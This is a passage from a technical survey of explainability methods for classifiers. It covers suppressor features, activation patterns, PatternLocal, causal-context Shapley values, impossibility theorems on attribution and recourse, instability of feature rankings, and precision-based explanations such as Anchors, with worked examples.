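The conditional Shapley value accounts for the correlation between the coordinates but still gives x2 a nonzero value. The expected score is 0 given x2 alone, 0.95 given x1 alone, and 0.69 given both. The Shapley value of x2 is half the change from 0.95 to 0.69, so it comes entirely from the case where x1 is already known.

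Shapley values can also divide the share of the label's variance that a regression explains among the features. Regressions fitted separately to each subset explain 56% of the variance with x1, none with x2 and 78% with both, so x2 receives half of the increase from 56% to 78%, or 11 percentage points. Wilming and colleagues also consider a version that needs less computation, which multiplies each weight of a single model by the coordinate's correlation with the label. This version assigns zero to x2, but Martin and Haufe point out that the result depends on this example and approximation.

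### Activation patterns

The activation pattern of a linear classifier is the vector Cov(x)w, where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its jth entry is the covariance between x_j and the score. Wilming and colleagues credit the idea to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others, who warned against reading a linear model's weights as measures of importance.

In the Gaussian model, the variance of x1 is 1 + s1², because both z and the noise contribute to it. The variance of x2 is s2² and the covariance between the two is ρs1s2. The entry for x2 is therefore

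αρs1s2 − (αρs1/s2)·s2² = 0.

The entry for x1 is

α(1 + s1²) − (αρs1/s2)·ρs1s2 = α(1 + s1²(1 − ρ²)),

or about 0.91. Wilming and colleagues print αs1²(1 − ρ²), about 0.20, which includes only the noise part of the covariance. The slip doesn't affect the zero for x2. But the printed formula would give x1 no importance if it had no noise, when x1 would determine the label perfectly.

The pattern gives x2 zero because the optimal classifier subtracts exactly enough of x2 to leave the score uncorrelated with it. If the classifier instead ignores x2 and uses x1 as its score, the pattern is (1.8, 0.51), so x2 gets a positive value even though neither the label nor the classifier depends on it. The average score given x2 alone is also zero for the optimal classifier, and it fails in the same way. These methods give the suppressor zero only when the classifier has learned to cancel it fully.

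### PatternLocal

An activation pattern gives one set of scores for a whole linear classifier. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to individual predictions of non-linear classifiers. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the classifier near the input, for example with LIME. It then weights the training examples by their similarity to the input and calculates how each coordinate varies with the linear model's output. It uses this output instead of the true label so that it explains the classifier rather than the task.

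They illustrate the method with a non-linear suppressor problem. Let u1, u2 and d be independent Gaussian quantities, and let

x1 = u1 + d,  x2 = u2 − d,  x3 = d.

The label is the sign of u1u2, so x3 only helps to remove d from the other two coordinates. The best score is (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals u1u2. Its gradient is (u2, u1, u1 − u2), so gradient methods give x3 a non-zero attribution unless u1 = u2. The covariance between x3 and the local linear model is always zero, because it equals Var(d) × (u2 − u1 + u1 − u2), where u1 and u2 have their values at the input.

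That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. If PatternLocal counts only training examples very close to the input, the coordinates are almost uncorrelated among them, and the method returns roughly the gradient again, including the score for x3. The user must therefore choose a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the noise is correlated but narrow enough for a linear model to fit. In a simulation with 2,500 points, Gjølbye and colleagues found that the average score of x3 was close to zero.

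The example also shows that PatternLocal lacks the statistical association property. x1 by itself is independent of the label because u2 is equally likely to have either sign, and the same argument applies to x2. PatternLocal still gives both non-zero scores, which seems right because the label depends on the two together.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much the importance scores must be moved to match the true lesions, so lower is better. With all scores included, PatternLocal had a distance of 0.166. Only LIME did worse, at 0.171. The other seven methods did better, including integrated gradients at 0.101 and simple edge detectors at 0.131 and 0.137. When the researchers kept only scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, 0.102, against 0.166 for integrated gradients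 and 0.196 for LIME. Even then, an average of 83% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, which varied far more between scans.

PatternLocal did better on a set of artificial images with planted shapes. It beat the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks, although edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over correlated noise. The researchers tuned PatternLocal and several rival methods by comparing explanations with the correct answers on validation images. A user with real scans would not have those answers, so may get worse results.

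### cc-Shapley

The last method in the previous section, Martin and Haufe's causal context Shapley value or cc-Shapley, sets the other coordinates from outside instead of observing them. For every set S of those coordinates, it measures the change

E[Y given x_j and do(x_S)] − E[Y given do(x_S)],

and it averages these changes with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the coordinates in S, written do(x_S), disconnects them from their normal causes. The coordinate x_j is only observed, so it can still receive credit for being a symptom of the label.

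Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is carbohydrate intake and Y is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise. The probability of diabetes is 15%, C has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise has standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. A reading of 135 by itself implies a 37% probability of diabetes. If the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate, the probability is only 0.3%, because breakfast accounts for the high reading. If the patient ate 20 units, it is 99.9%.

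For the patient who ate 100 units, the ordinary Shapley values are about 0.04 for glucose and −0.18 for carbohydrates. Someone could misread the second number as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Under cc-Shapley, the glucose score is still 0.04, but the carbohydrate score is zero. This is because setting the glucose reading from outside would break its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so knowing C would provide no information about Y. However, cc-Shapley loses additive completeness. The two ordinary scores add up to −0.15, the change from the average probability of 15% to the patient's 0.3%. The cc-Shapley scores add up to 0.04, even though the patient's probability is below average.

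In another synthetic example, body mass index increases the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values have the opposite sign because average blood sugar and the glucose reading are both colliders. Its cc-Shapley values have the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and examined how accounting for a second feature changed the importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's importance substantially, but setting its value from outside did not. In a protein dataset with a known causal diagram, some high concentrations of the protein P38 had negative ordinary Shapley values, and the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the results for each protein alone.

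These calculations require a causal diagram with no hidden common causes. In the linear experiment, an algorithm recovered the diagram from data, but the algorithm relied on the models being linear with non-Gaussian noise. Martin and Haufe don't apply the method to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it fits two models for each combination of a feature and a context, and 20 columns give 524,288 contexts per feature.

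### Do explanations need the property?

People use attributions to check models and data, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change in the world. Haufe and colleagues argue that popular attribution methods cannot reliably serve these uses. The uses assume that an important feature is associated with the label, but the methods give importance to suppressors, which have no such association.

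The premise about popular methods is well supported, because one counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the property in general, and the Gaussian model provides one for most of the methods in the table. It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread and give examples, such as lighting and weather in photographs, but don't estimate how common they are.

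Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the label, and that it is unclear what score an imperfect one should get. Suppose x2 = 0.1z + η2 in the Gaussian model. The optimal weights barely change, to about 0.73 and −0.69, but x2 is now associated with the label, so the property no longer restricts its score. The negative weight is still misleading, because higher values of x2 now make the label +1 slightly more likely.

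The premise about uses is most convincing for checking a model against expert knowledge. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to a disease might reject a good model because age has a high score. Similarly, the weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may remove that attribute's effect from another column, and an auditor who sees only the weight could mistake it for discrimination.

An intervention should change features that affect the label, and association with the label is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. In the Gaussian model, x1 is associated with the label, but changing x1 has no effect on the label because the label causes x1. If two independent bits determine the label by XOR, changing either bit changes the label, although neither is associated with it. The premise is also incomplete for scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues mention diseases that depend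 on complex interactions between unknown genetic factors, but if such an interaction has the form of XOR, a method with the property must give every gene involved a score of zero.

One objection is that the classifier does respond to x2. In the Gaussian model, raising x2 by 1 while keeping x1 fixed lowers the score by 0.71, which can change the predicted class. If x2 comes from a sensor that gets stuck at zero, accuracy drops from 97% to 87%, so the engineer who maintains that sensor needs an explanation of f that includes x2.

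Haufe and colleagues reply by questioning what it means for a model to use a feature. They consider the case x1 = y − x2, where the best classifier adds the two coordinates and recovers y exactly. If the real quantity behind x2 changes, x1 changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters the number entered for x2 without changing x1 to match. In the Gaussian model, the optimal score is also independent of x2 across the data, but whether a real change in x2 would affect the score depends on why the noise is correlated. The objection and the reply are compatible because they concern different changes. A single importance score cannot show both that x2 influences the classifier and that it is unrelated to the label, but an explanation could report the two facts separately.

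XOR leads to a more serious objection, because predicting the label requires both coordinates, but the property requires both to score zero. Martin and Haufe accept this point. (Their printed example multiplies two bits with values 0 and 1, so each bit is associated with the label. It works as intended if the values are −1 and +1.) Applying the property to pairs of coordinates would not help, because the pair is associated with the label in both XOR and the Gaussian model, and removing x2 loses information in both.

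Data alone cannot always distinguish a suppressor from a feature that determines the label jointly with another feature. In one case, x1 and x2 are independent fair bits, and the label is positive when they differ. In a second case, x2 is a fair bit independent of the label, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A sensor records x1 as 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, but reverses the reading when x2 = 1. The joint distribution of x1, x2 and the label is the same in both cases, but x2 helps determine the label in the first and only adds noise to x1 in the second. With labels −1 and +1, the cc-Shapley scores of x1 and x2 at a positive input are (½, ½) in the first case and (½, 0) in the second.

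In both cases x1 scores ½ although it is independent of the label, so cc-Shapley does not strictly have the statistical association property either. Martin and Haufe prove that a coordinate scores zero if the causal diagram has no open path between it and the label. Their result implies the statistical association property only if every open path produces a statistical dependence, and XOR has open paths that do not. Their answer to the objection therefore replaces the original statistical requirement with a causal one.

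Haufe and colleagues' main recommendation does not depend on choosing this property. They observe that researchers often design an explanation algorithm without defining the problem it should solve. LIME's creators, for example, did not specify which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers should then test the method with proofs and with data whose correct explanations are known. Different users will need different definitions of a correct explanation. No proof can show that a definition matches what users had in mind, so Haufe and colleagues recommend developing it with people from several disciplines.

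They also argue that simpler models don't remove the need for this work. The weights of the linear classifier in the Gaussian model, 0.70 and −0.71, are easy to read, but you can't tell from them alone that x2 is a suppressor. If the noise in the two coordinates were independent, the same weights would mean that x2 carried its own information about the label.

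## Inferring how the classifier responds to a changed feature

After a bank turns down a loan application, the applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. This question concerns the influence of income on f, but only for one applicant, over a limited range and in one direction. People often answer it with an attribution, taking a positive score for income to mean that more income would help and a score near zero to mean that income makes no difference. For example, one clinical study concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on survival.

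Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be wrong for SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two common properties. (The journal PNAS published the paper in 2024.)

### The inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution as a function of the model f, the input x and a baseline distribution μ. The model outputs a number, such as the probability of the positive class. The baseline is usually the training data for SHAP and a single input, such as an all-black image, for integrated gradients.

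The user sees the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about f near x, for example that f rises with feature j or that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting "f rises". The test's specificity is its lowest probability of keeping "f rises" among all models that rise with feature j, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting "f rises" among all models that fall with it. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects "f rises" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two also sum to 1 at any other fixed rejection rate.

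The two properties are additive completeness and linearity. Additive completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Linearity requires that when f is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d), the score of feature j equals the score it would get if f_j were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, as do integrated gradients if f is smooth enough. The theorem is that, under two assumptions described below, the specificity and sensitivity of any test based on a method with both properties add up to at most 1, so no such test can guarantee a better result than random guessing.

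### Four functions of one feature

With only one feature, additive completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the mean of f. We can therefore reverse the slope at x without changing the score, by keeping f(x) the same and changing f far from x to restore the mean.

Suppose the feature t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4 in the baseline, and the user is at t = 3. All four functions below are continuous.

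| Function | Formula from 0 to 2 | Formula from 2 to 4 | Value at 3 | Mean | Score | Near t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | t | 3 | 2 | 1 | rises |
| B | 3t − 2 | 6 − t | 3 | 2 | 1 | falls |
| C | 2t − 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | flat |
| D | 8 − 3t | t | 3 | 4 | −1 | rises |

A, B and C have the same score, but increasing t raises the output of A, lowers that of B and has no effect on C. A and D are identical from 2 to 4, yet their scores have opposite signs.

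The proof needs only a pair like A and B. Suppose a test rejects "f rises" with probability p when the score is 1. Since A rises, the specificity is at most 1 − p, and since B falls, the sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1. Linearity extends the argument to any number of features, because feature j must get the same score in a model that depends only on it as in the one-feature case.

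Integrated gradients with the single baseline t = 0 give a score of f(3) − f(0), which is 3 for A. The function that equals 2t up to t = 2 and 6 − t afterwards also scores 3, but it is decreasing at t = 3.

The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some probability to values of feature j outside the range the user cares about, because otherwise changing f outside that range would not affect the mean. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can represent any continuous function made of straight-line pieces.

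Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how to change an unfavourable decision. This requires knowing at least whether to increase or decrease a feature, and A and B show that the score may not be enough to determine this. The second is checking whether f responds to a feature that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A and C show that the score may not be enough for this task either.

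### Exceptions and a possible reply

The theorem does not cover linear models, where dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from its average gives the weight. This fails only when x_j is exactly average, since the score is then zero whatever the weight. The sign of the score alone does not show whether increasing the feature helps. Even if more income always helps, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income.

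A user can infer the response to a very small change from the gradient, which gives the slope at x, but not from SHAP or integrated gradients, which give A, B and C the same score however small the change. The gradient is reliable only over a range that depends on the model, and in their proof Bilodeau and colleagues choose this range after fixing f. A user who knows only the gradient cannot tell whether a function that is flat at x becomes steep a little further away.

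The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, because they aren't linear in this sense. In the earlier example with two copies of a bit, f depends only on x1, so linearity requires a score of zero for x2, but its conditional score is ½. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional values and leave the proof to future work.

Someone who uses SHAP could accept the theorem and still defend the scores as measurements of a different quantity. In the table, a score of 1 correctly measures how much the output would fall, on average, if a random draw from the baseline replaced t = 3. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues addressed a question of this kind. But this measurement doesn't help an applicant decide whether to raise or lower t.

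### Average models and trained networks

A guarantee must cover the worst case, but training may rarely produce a function like B. So Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over simple models of the form f(x) = ax^n − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The user's input is x = 1.

For n = 2 and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The slope and the score therefore have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. In general, their signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time if the mean of x^n is between ½ and 1.

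The proof also sets the mean of the baseline to zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. The condition matters because the signs disagree only about 6% of the time when n = 2 and the baseline has a mean of 0.8 and a mean square of 0.7.

The experiments used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks and computed feature attributions for 20 test inputs. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the network actually responded. In the recourse task, the test predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output if the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. In the task about features that f should ignore, it predicted a strong response if the absolute value of the attribution exceeded a threshold.

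SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over random points near x, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on the image data.

The recourse test, however, ignores whether x_j is above or below the baseline. In a linear model with the average as the baseline, the score has the same sign as the weight only when x_j is above average. For a feature spread evenly around its average, the test would therefore do no better than chance, even though the weight's sign can be worked out from the score and whether x_j is above or below average. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, which for the tables were the averages. No value is below the minimum, so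 in a linear model the sign would always be right. The theorem does not have this weakness, since it covers tests that use x and the baseline.

### Querying the model

Anyone who can run f can change the feature and observe the output. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 when a feature increases by up to 0.05, and knows that f never changes by more than the feature does. If there is such a change, the output must differ from f(x) on a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is 20% of the range. Each random query has at least that chance of landing there, so 11 queries find the change with at least 91% probability. If f doesn't respond at all, no query will falsely indicate a change.

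The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90%. They present this as a starting point for more efficient methods with similar guarantees. The user also needs access to f and a limit on how fast its output can change.

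### Recourse and robustness

Researchers often want explanations to be robust, meaning that similar applicants should get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, formalise this by requiring the attribution to change continuously with x. They also define recourse sensitivity, which requires that if some change within a person's reach would improve the output enough, the attribution, read as a direction of movement, points towards such a change. They prove that for a broad range of definitions of "enough", there is a continuous f for which no attribution method has both properties.

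The proof idea uses f(x) = x². Suppose the user wants to increase the output by 2 and can move x by at most 2. Moving left works if x is at most 0.5, and moving right works if x is at least −0.5. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.5 and positive above 0.5. If it is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between. At that point the user could succeed by moving either way, but the attribution gives no direction.

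A classifier can have the same problem. For example, f might output −1 inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin and +1 outside it. The shortest way out is to the right from (0.01, 0) and to the left from (−0.01, 0), so two nearly identical people get opposite advice.

The paper's main example comes from van Erven's trouble getting a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although a darker background could have made the picture acceptable.

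This theorem covers all attribution methods, including the gradient and counterfactual explanations, but the conflict arises near inputs where the required direction switches. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers fewer methods but applies at any input that meets its assumptions. The conflict disappears if the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, as they do for linear classifiers. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Each person then has a single nearest point in the set, which moves gradually as their features change.

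In other cases, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse. They also suggest reporting several directions, since a list of options can change gradually even when the best option changes abruptly.

### Changing the prediction without changing the label

Correct advice about how to change f(x) may still lead to bad decisions, because f(x) can change while the true label stays the same. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features take on the label probability that normally goes with the new features. In the defiant case, they keep their old probability. For example, a patient who takes cough drops might change the output of a classifier that diagnoses Covid from symptoms, but would still have Covid.

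The Bayes-optimal classifier rejects a loan applicant who has a 10% chance of repaying, and this decision is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest counterfactual is on the decision boundary, where the classifier outputs +1 and applicants usually have a 50% chance of repaying. If the applicant moves there, the new decision is wrong 50% of the time in the compliant case and 90% of the time in the defiant case.

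Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse of this kind increases the error rate of a Bayes-optimal classifier if η is one half on the boundary and some rejected people follow the advice. In an example with two Gaussian classes where everyone follows the advice, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case.

The part of this result about compliant moves depends on labels being uncertain. In a two-class data space with f = c, a compliant move to an input with f = +1 makes the true label +1 as well, so it causes no error, whereas a defiant move always causes one.

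Fokkema and colleagues tested the compliant case with ten classifiers on artificial and real data. The real datasets don't include the labels people would have after changing their features, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with a separate model. The error rate usually rose. On census data with one counterfactual method, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The researchers suggest that decreases like this occur when a classifier is no better than guessing among the people it rejects.

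Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliable enough for wide use. But the error rate is a questionable measure of harm in the compliant case. The applicant above has really improved, from a 10% to a 50% chance of repaying, yet this counts as a loss under that measure because the outcome is harder to predict. They acknowledge that results might differ if applicants and lenders valued outcomes differently.

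A lender can also prepare for recourse by making its threshold stricter. The same people get loans as before, whether everyone's move is defiant or compliant. If the moves are defiant, the only effect is extra work, but if they are compliant, some people must become more likely to repay before they get a loan.

### Rankings across retrained models

A bank may also retrain its model, and the new model may rank the features differently even if the data are the same. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint of May 2026 by three independent researchers, claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define these terms for global importance scores, such as the average size of a feature's Shapley values:

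- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places j above k whenever the model gives j a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, which has nothing to do with additive completeness.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property: for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. No single fixed order can agree with both models, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The copies example has this property under marginal Shapley values but not under conditional ones.

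The claim in the title of Caraker and colleagues' paper is too broad, because correlation alone does not produce the Rashomon property. They derive the property for features that are interchangeable in the data, with a training algorithm that treats them alike. The derivation also requires that trained models almost never give the two features exactly equal scores, and they describe their argument for this as informal. In their loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order of importance never became unstable.

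Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step. The formalization has 305 theorems and lemmas, 16 axioms and no unproved steps. Lean confirms that the main theorem's conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that any real dataset has the property. AI agents wrote most of the formal proofs in a single session, but this matters little for their validity because Lean checks every step. Formalizing the proofs also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.

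Lean cannot check whether the remaining axioms describe real models. The preprint uses them to derive, for example, that gradient-boosted trees use the dominant feature of a correlated group 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the others, where ρ is the correlation. The formula gives a ratio of 5.3 at ρ = 0.9, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction and fit a correction to it. The preprint also wrongly says that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues proves additive completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although marginal Shapley values have both.

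The preprint's survey does not depend on these proofs. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had its less common importance order in more than 10% of the models. They recommend averaging importance scores over about 25 models and reporting a tie when the order remains unclear. This requires about 25 times as much training. The averages also describe the set of models, so an applicant who wants to know how the bank's current model would respond to a changed feature still has to examine that model.

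## Feature subsets that settle the class

With an attribution score, the user has to infer what happens when the input changes. Another kind of explanation shows this directly by identifying a part of the input such that other inputs with the same part almost always have the same class. In the three-bit example, where the label is +1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, {x1 = 0} is such an explanation because every input that contains it is negative. A feature here is a partial input z of this kind, and its precision measures how often inputs containing z have the same class as the original input.

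### Precision for the label and for the classifier

Let y be the input to explain and z a feature contained in y. The precision of z for the label map c is

P( c(x) = c(y) given z ⊆ x ),

where x is a random input from 𝒟. Replacing c with f gives the precision of z for the classifier. Both versions are in use: Wäldchen and colleagues work with c, whereas Wäldchen's paper on certificates introduces precision with f.

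A feature subset can have different precision for f and for c. Suppose f outputs +1 whenever x1 = 1. At the input (1, 1, 0), which f classifies correctly, {x1 = 1} has precision 1 for f but ½ for c. At (1, 0, 0), which f misclassifies, {x2 = 0} has precision 1 for c and ½ for f.

The two precisions of z can differ widely even when f has a low error rate. When f classifies y correctly, the difference is at most the error rate of f divided by the probability of z. If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, the difference is at most 2 percentage points for a feature found in half of all inputs, but it can reach 50 points for a feature found in 2% of them.

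If S is the set of coordinates in z, the precision for f equals ½(1 + f(y)v(S)), where v(S) is the conditional value function from the discussion of Shapley values. Shapley values divide the output among all coordinates, whereas finding a precise feature means finding a small set S that almost determines the output by itself.

### Sufficient reasons and Anchors

The strictest version, which logicians studied first, is the sufficient reason. A sufficient reason for f's output at y is a feature z such that f gives the same output on every possible input containing z, and no smaller part of z has this property. It is also called a "prime implicant explanation" or an "abductive explanation". With f = c, the input (0, 0, 1) has two sufficient reasons, {x1 = 0} and {x2 = 0}, while (1, 1, 0) has only {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}.

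A sufficient reason always has precision 1 for f, but a feature subset with precision 1 may not be logically sufficient. In the earlier example where x2 is a copy of x1 and f depends only on x1, {x2 = 1} has precision 1 at (1, 1) because x1 is also 1 in every input that occurs with x2 = 1. It is not logically sufficient, since f outputs −1 at the impossible input (0, 1). Conditional and marginal Shapley values disagree for the same reason.

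Requiring certainty also makes explanations long, because a single exception among millions of inputs rules out a subset of features. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found in a test on 50 images of handwritten digits that making the guarantee even slightly probabilistic simplified the explanations considerably.

Adding coordinates to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, but adding them to a set with precision below 1 can lower its precision. At (1, 0, 0), which has the label −1, the empty feature has precision ¾ for c, {x1 = 1} has precision ½, and {x1 = 1, x2 = 0} has precision 1. In a search that adds one coordinate at a time, precision may therefore have to fall before it rises.

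*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known method of this kind. It describes an anchor, a rule with high precision for f, as a local, "sufficient" condition for the prediction. Their algorithm works with any classifier and guarantees its results with high probability. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none.

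On tables of numbers, an anchor is a list of conditions that describe a box around the input, and the user sets a precision threshold. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives an example from census data, where a classifier predicts that a 38-year-old farm worker earns at most $50,000. With a threshold of 0.5, the anchor applies to 7,438 test records, and the classifier makes the same prediction for 7,049 of them (95%). With a threshold of 0.95, the anchor has more conditions and applies to only 1,690 records, of which 1,655 (98%) get the same prediction.

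The longer anchor requires a score of at most nine on an education scale, no capital gains, and a census sampling weight of at most 116,736. The sampling weight is the number of people a record represents and has no obvious connection with income. A feature can thus be precise without being a reason a person would accept.

### Average precision and class information

Precision describes one feature at one input. A feature selector M picks a feature M(y) for every input y. Wäldchen and colleagues define the average precision of M as the mean precision of M(y) when y is drawn at random from 𝒟.

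They also measure features by entropy. The class information of z is

H(c) − H(c given z ⊆ x),

the entropy of the label minus its entropy among inputs that contain z. A lower bound on its average follows from the average precision in two steps. With two classes, the entropy of the label given z depends only on the precision p of z. It equals H_b(p), the entropy formula given earlier, applied to p. The function H_b is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of H_b(p) over the selected features is then at most H_b of the average precision. So

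average class information ≥ H(c) − H_b(average precision).

The three-bit example shows how much the second step can lose. Suppose each feature may contain only one coordinate. For a negative input, the selector picks a coordinate equal to 0, which settles the label. For a positive input, no single coordinate settles the label, so the selector picks {x1 = 1}.

| First two bits | Selected feature | Share of inputs | Precision for c | Class information (bits) |
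|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 or 0, 1 | {x1 = 0} | 1/2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1, 0 | {x2 = 0} | 1/4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1 | {x1 = 1} | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.19 |

The average precision is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. Since H_b(0.875) is about 0.54, the bound guarantees 0.81 − 0.54 = 0.27 bits. The true average is 0.56 bits. The bound is lower because it must also hold when every feature has a precision of 0.875, which leaves more uncertainty than a mix of perfect and useless features.

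An average precision also needs a baseline, because a selector that always returns the empty feature reveals nothing but still has an average precision of (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625 in this example.

The class information of {x1 = 1} is negative because seeing x1 = 1 raises the uncertainty about the label from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Wäldchen and colleagues call class information "mutual information", but ordinary mutual information is never negative. It averages over both values of x1, and the drop in uncertainty when x1 = 0 outweighs the rise when x1 = 1. Class information uses only the inputs that have the feature, so it is negative whenever seeing the feature moves the probabilities of the two classes closer to even. This cannot happen if the probabilities are already even.

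Class information also does not depend on which class a feature favors. A feature with a precision of 0.1 has as much class information as one with a precision of 0.9, but it is evidence for the wrong class.

A high average could hide some poor features, and a lemma by Wäldchen and colleagues limits how many. For any δ above 0, the selected feature has a precision of at least 1 − δ with probability at least

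1 − (1 − average precision)/δ.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the shortfall, which is 1 minus the precision. Because the shortfall is never negative, the probability that it is at least δ is at most its mean divided by δ. With an average precision of 0.99 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs get a feature with a precision of 0.9 or more. In the three-bit example, the inequality allows at most 0.125/0.5 = 25% of inputs to have a shortfall of ½ or more, and exactly 25% do. The lemma doesn't identify the inputs with a large shortfall, which could all belong to one small group of people.

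### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues extend the idea to explanations that are not partial inputs. Their framework takes a classifier f and a function that assigns an explanation to every input, and defines two measures of how faithful the explanations are to f:

- Consistency is the probability that f gives the same output for a random input y and for another random input that received the same explanation.
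- Sufficiency is the probability that f gives the same output for y and for another random input to which y's explanation applies, whether or not that input received it.

For anchors, sufficiency is the average precision for f. In the three-bit example with f = c, the selector in the table has a sufficiency of 0.875 because some negative inputs contain {x1 = 1}. Its consistency is still 1 because it assigns {x1 = 1} only to positive inputs.

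Consistency measures how well someone could recover the prediction from the explanation alone. It equals the accuracy of a person who guesses the class at random, in the proportions found among inputs with that explanation. This person's error rate is at most twice that of the best possible guesser.

Consistency can be easy to achieve. SHAP is perfectly consistent because of additive completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the prediction. They would still do so if all the credit went to the wrong coordinate. Dasgupta and colleagues don't assess the sufficiency of SHAP or LIME, because it is unclear when one input's scores apply to another input. A nearest counterfactual can be tested, because it implies that every input closer to y than the counterfactual has the same output as y.

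To estimate either measure from n random inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues take each input in turn, find the other sampled inputs that match its explanation, and calculate the share with the same prediction. An input without any match counts as zero. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n − 1)q(π)) )²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share that match it. The second term reflects explanations too rare to check. If every explanation matches 1% of inputs, the sum in brackets is 0.37 with 101 samples and 0.007 with 501.

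If all explanations are different, no estimator of consistency or sufficiency works. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that look identical on every finite sample, although both measures equal 1 for one explainer and 0.5 for the other.

They tested the estimates on a linear model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. Each explainer highlighted words in the review.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
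|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
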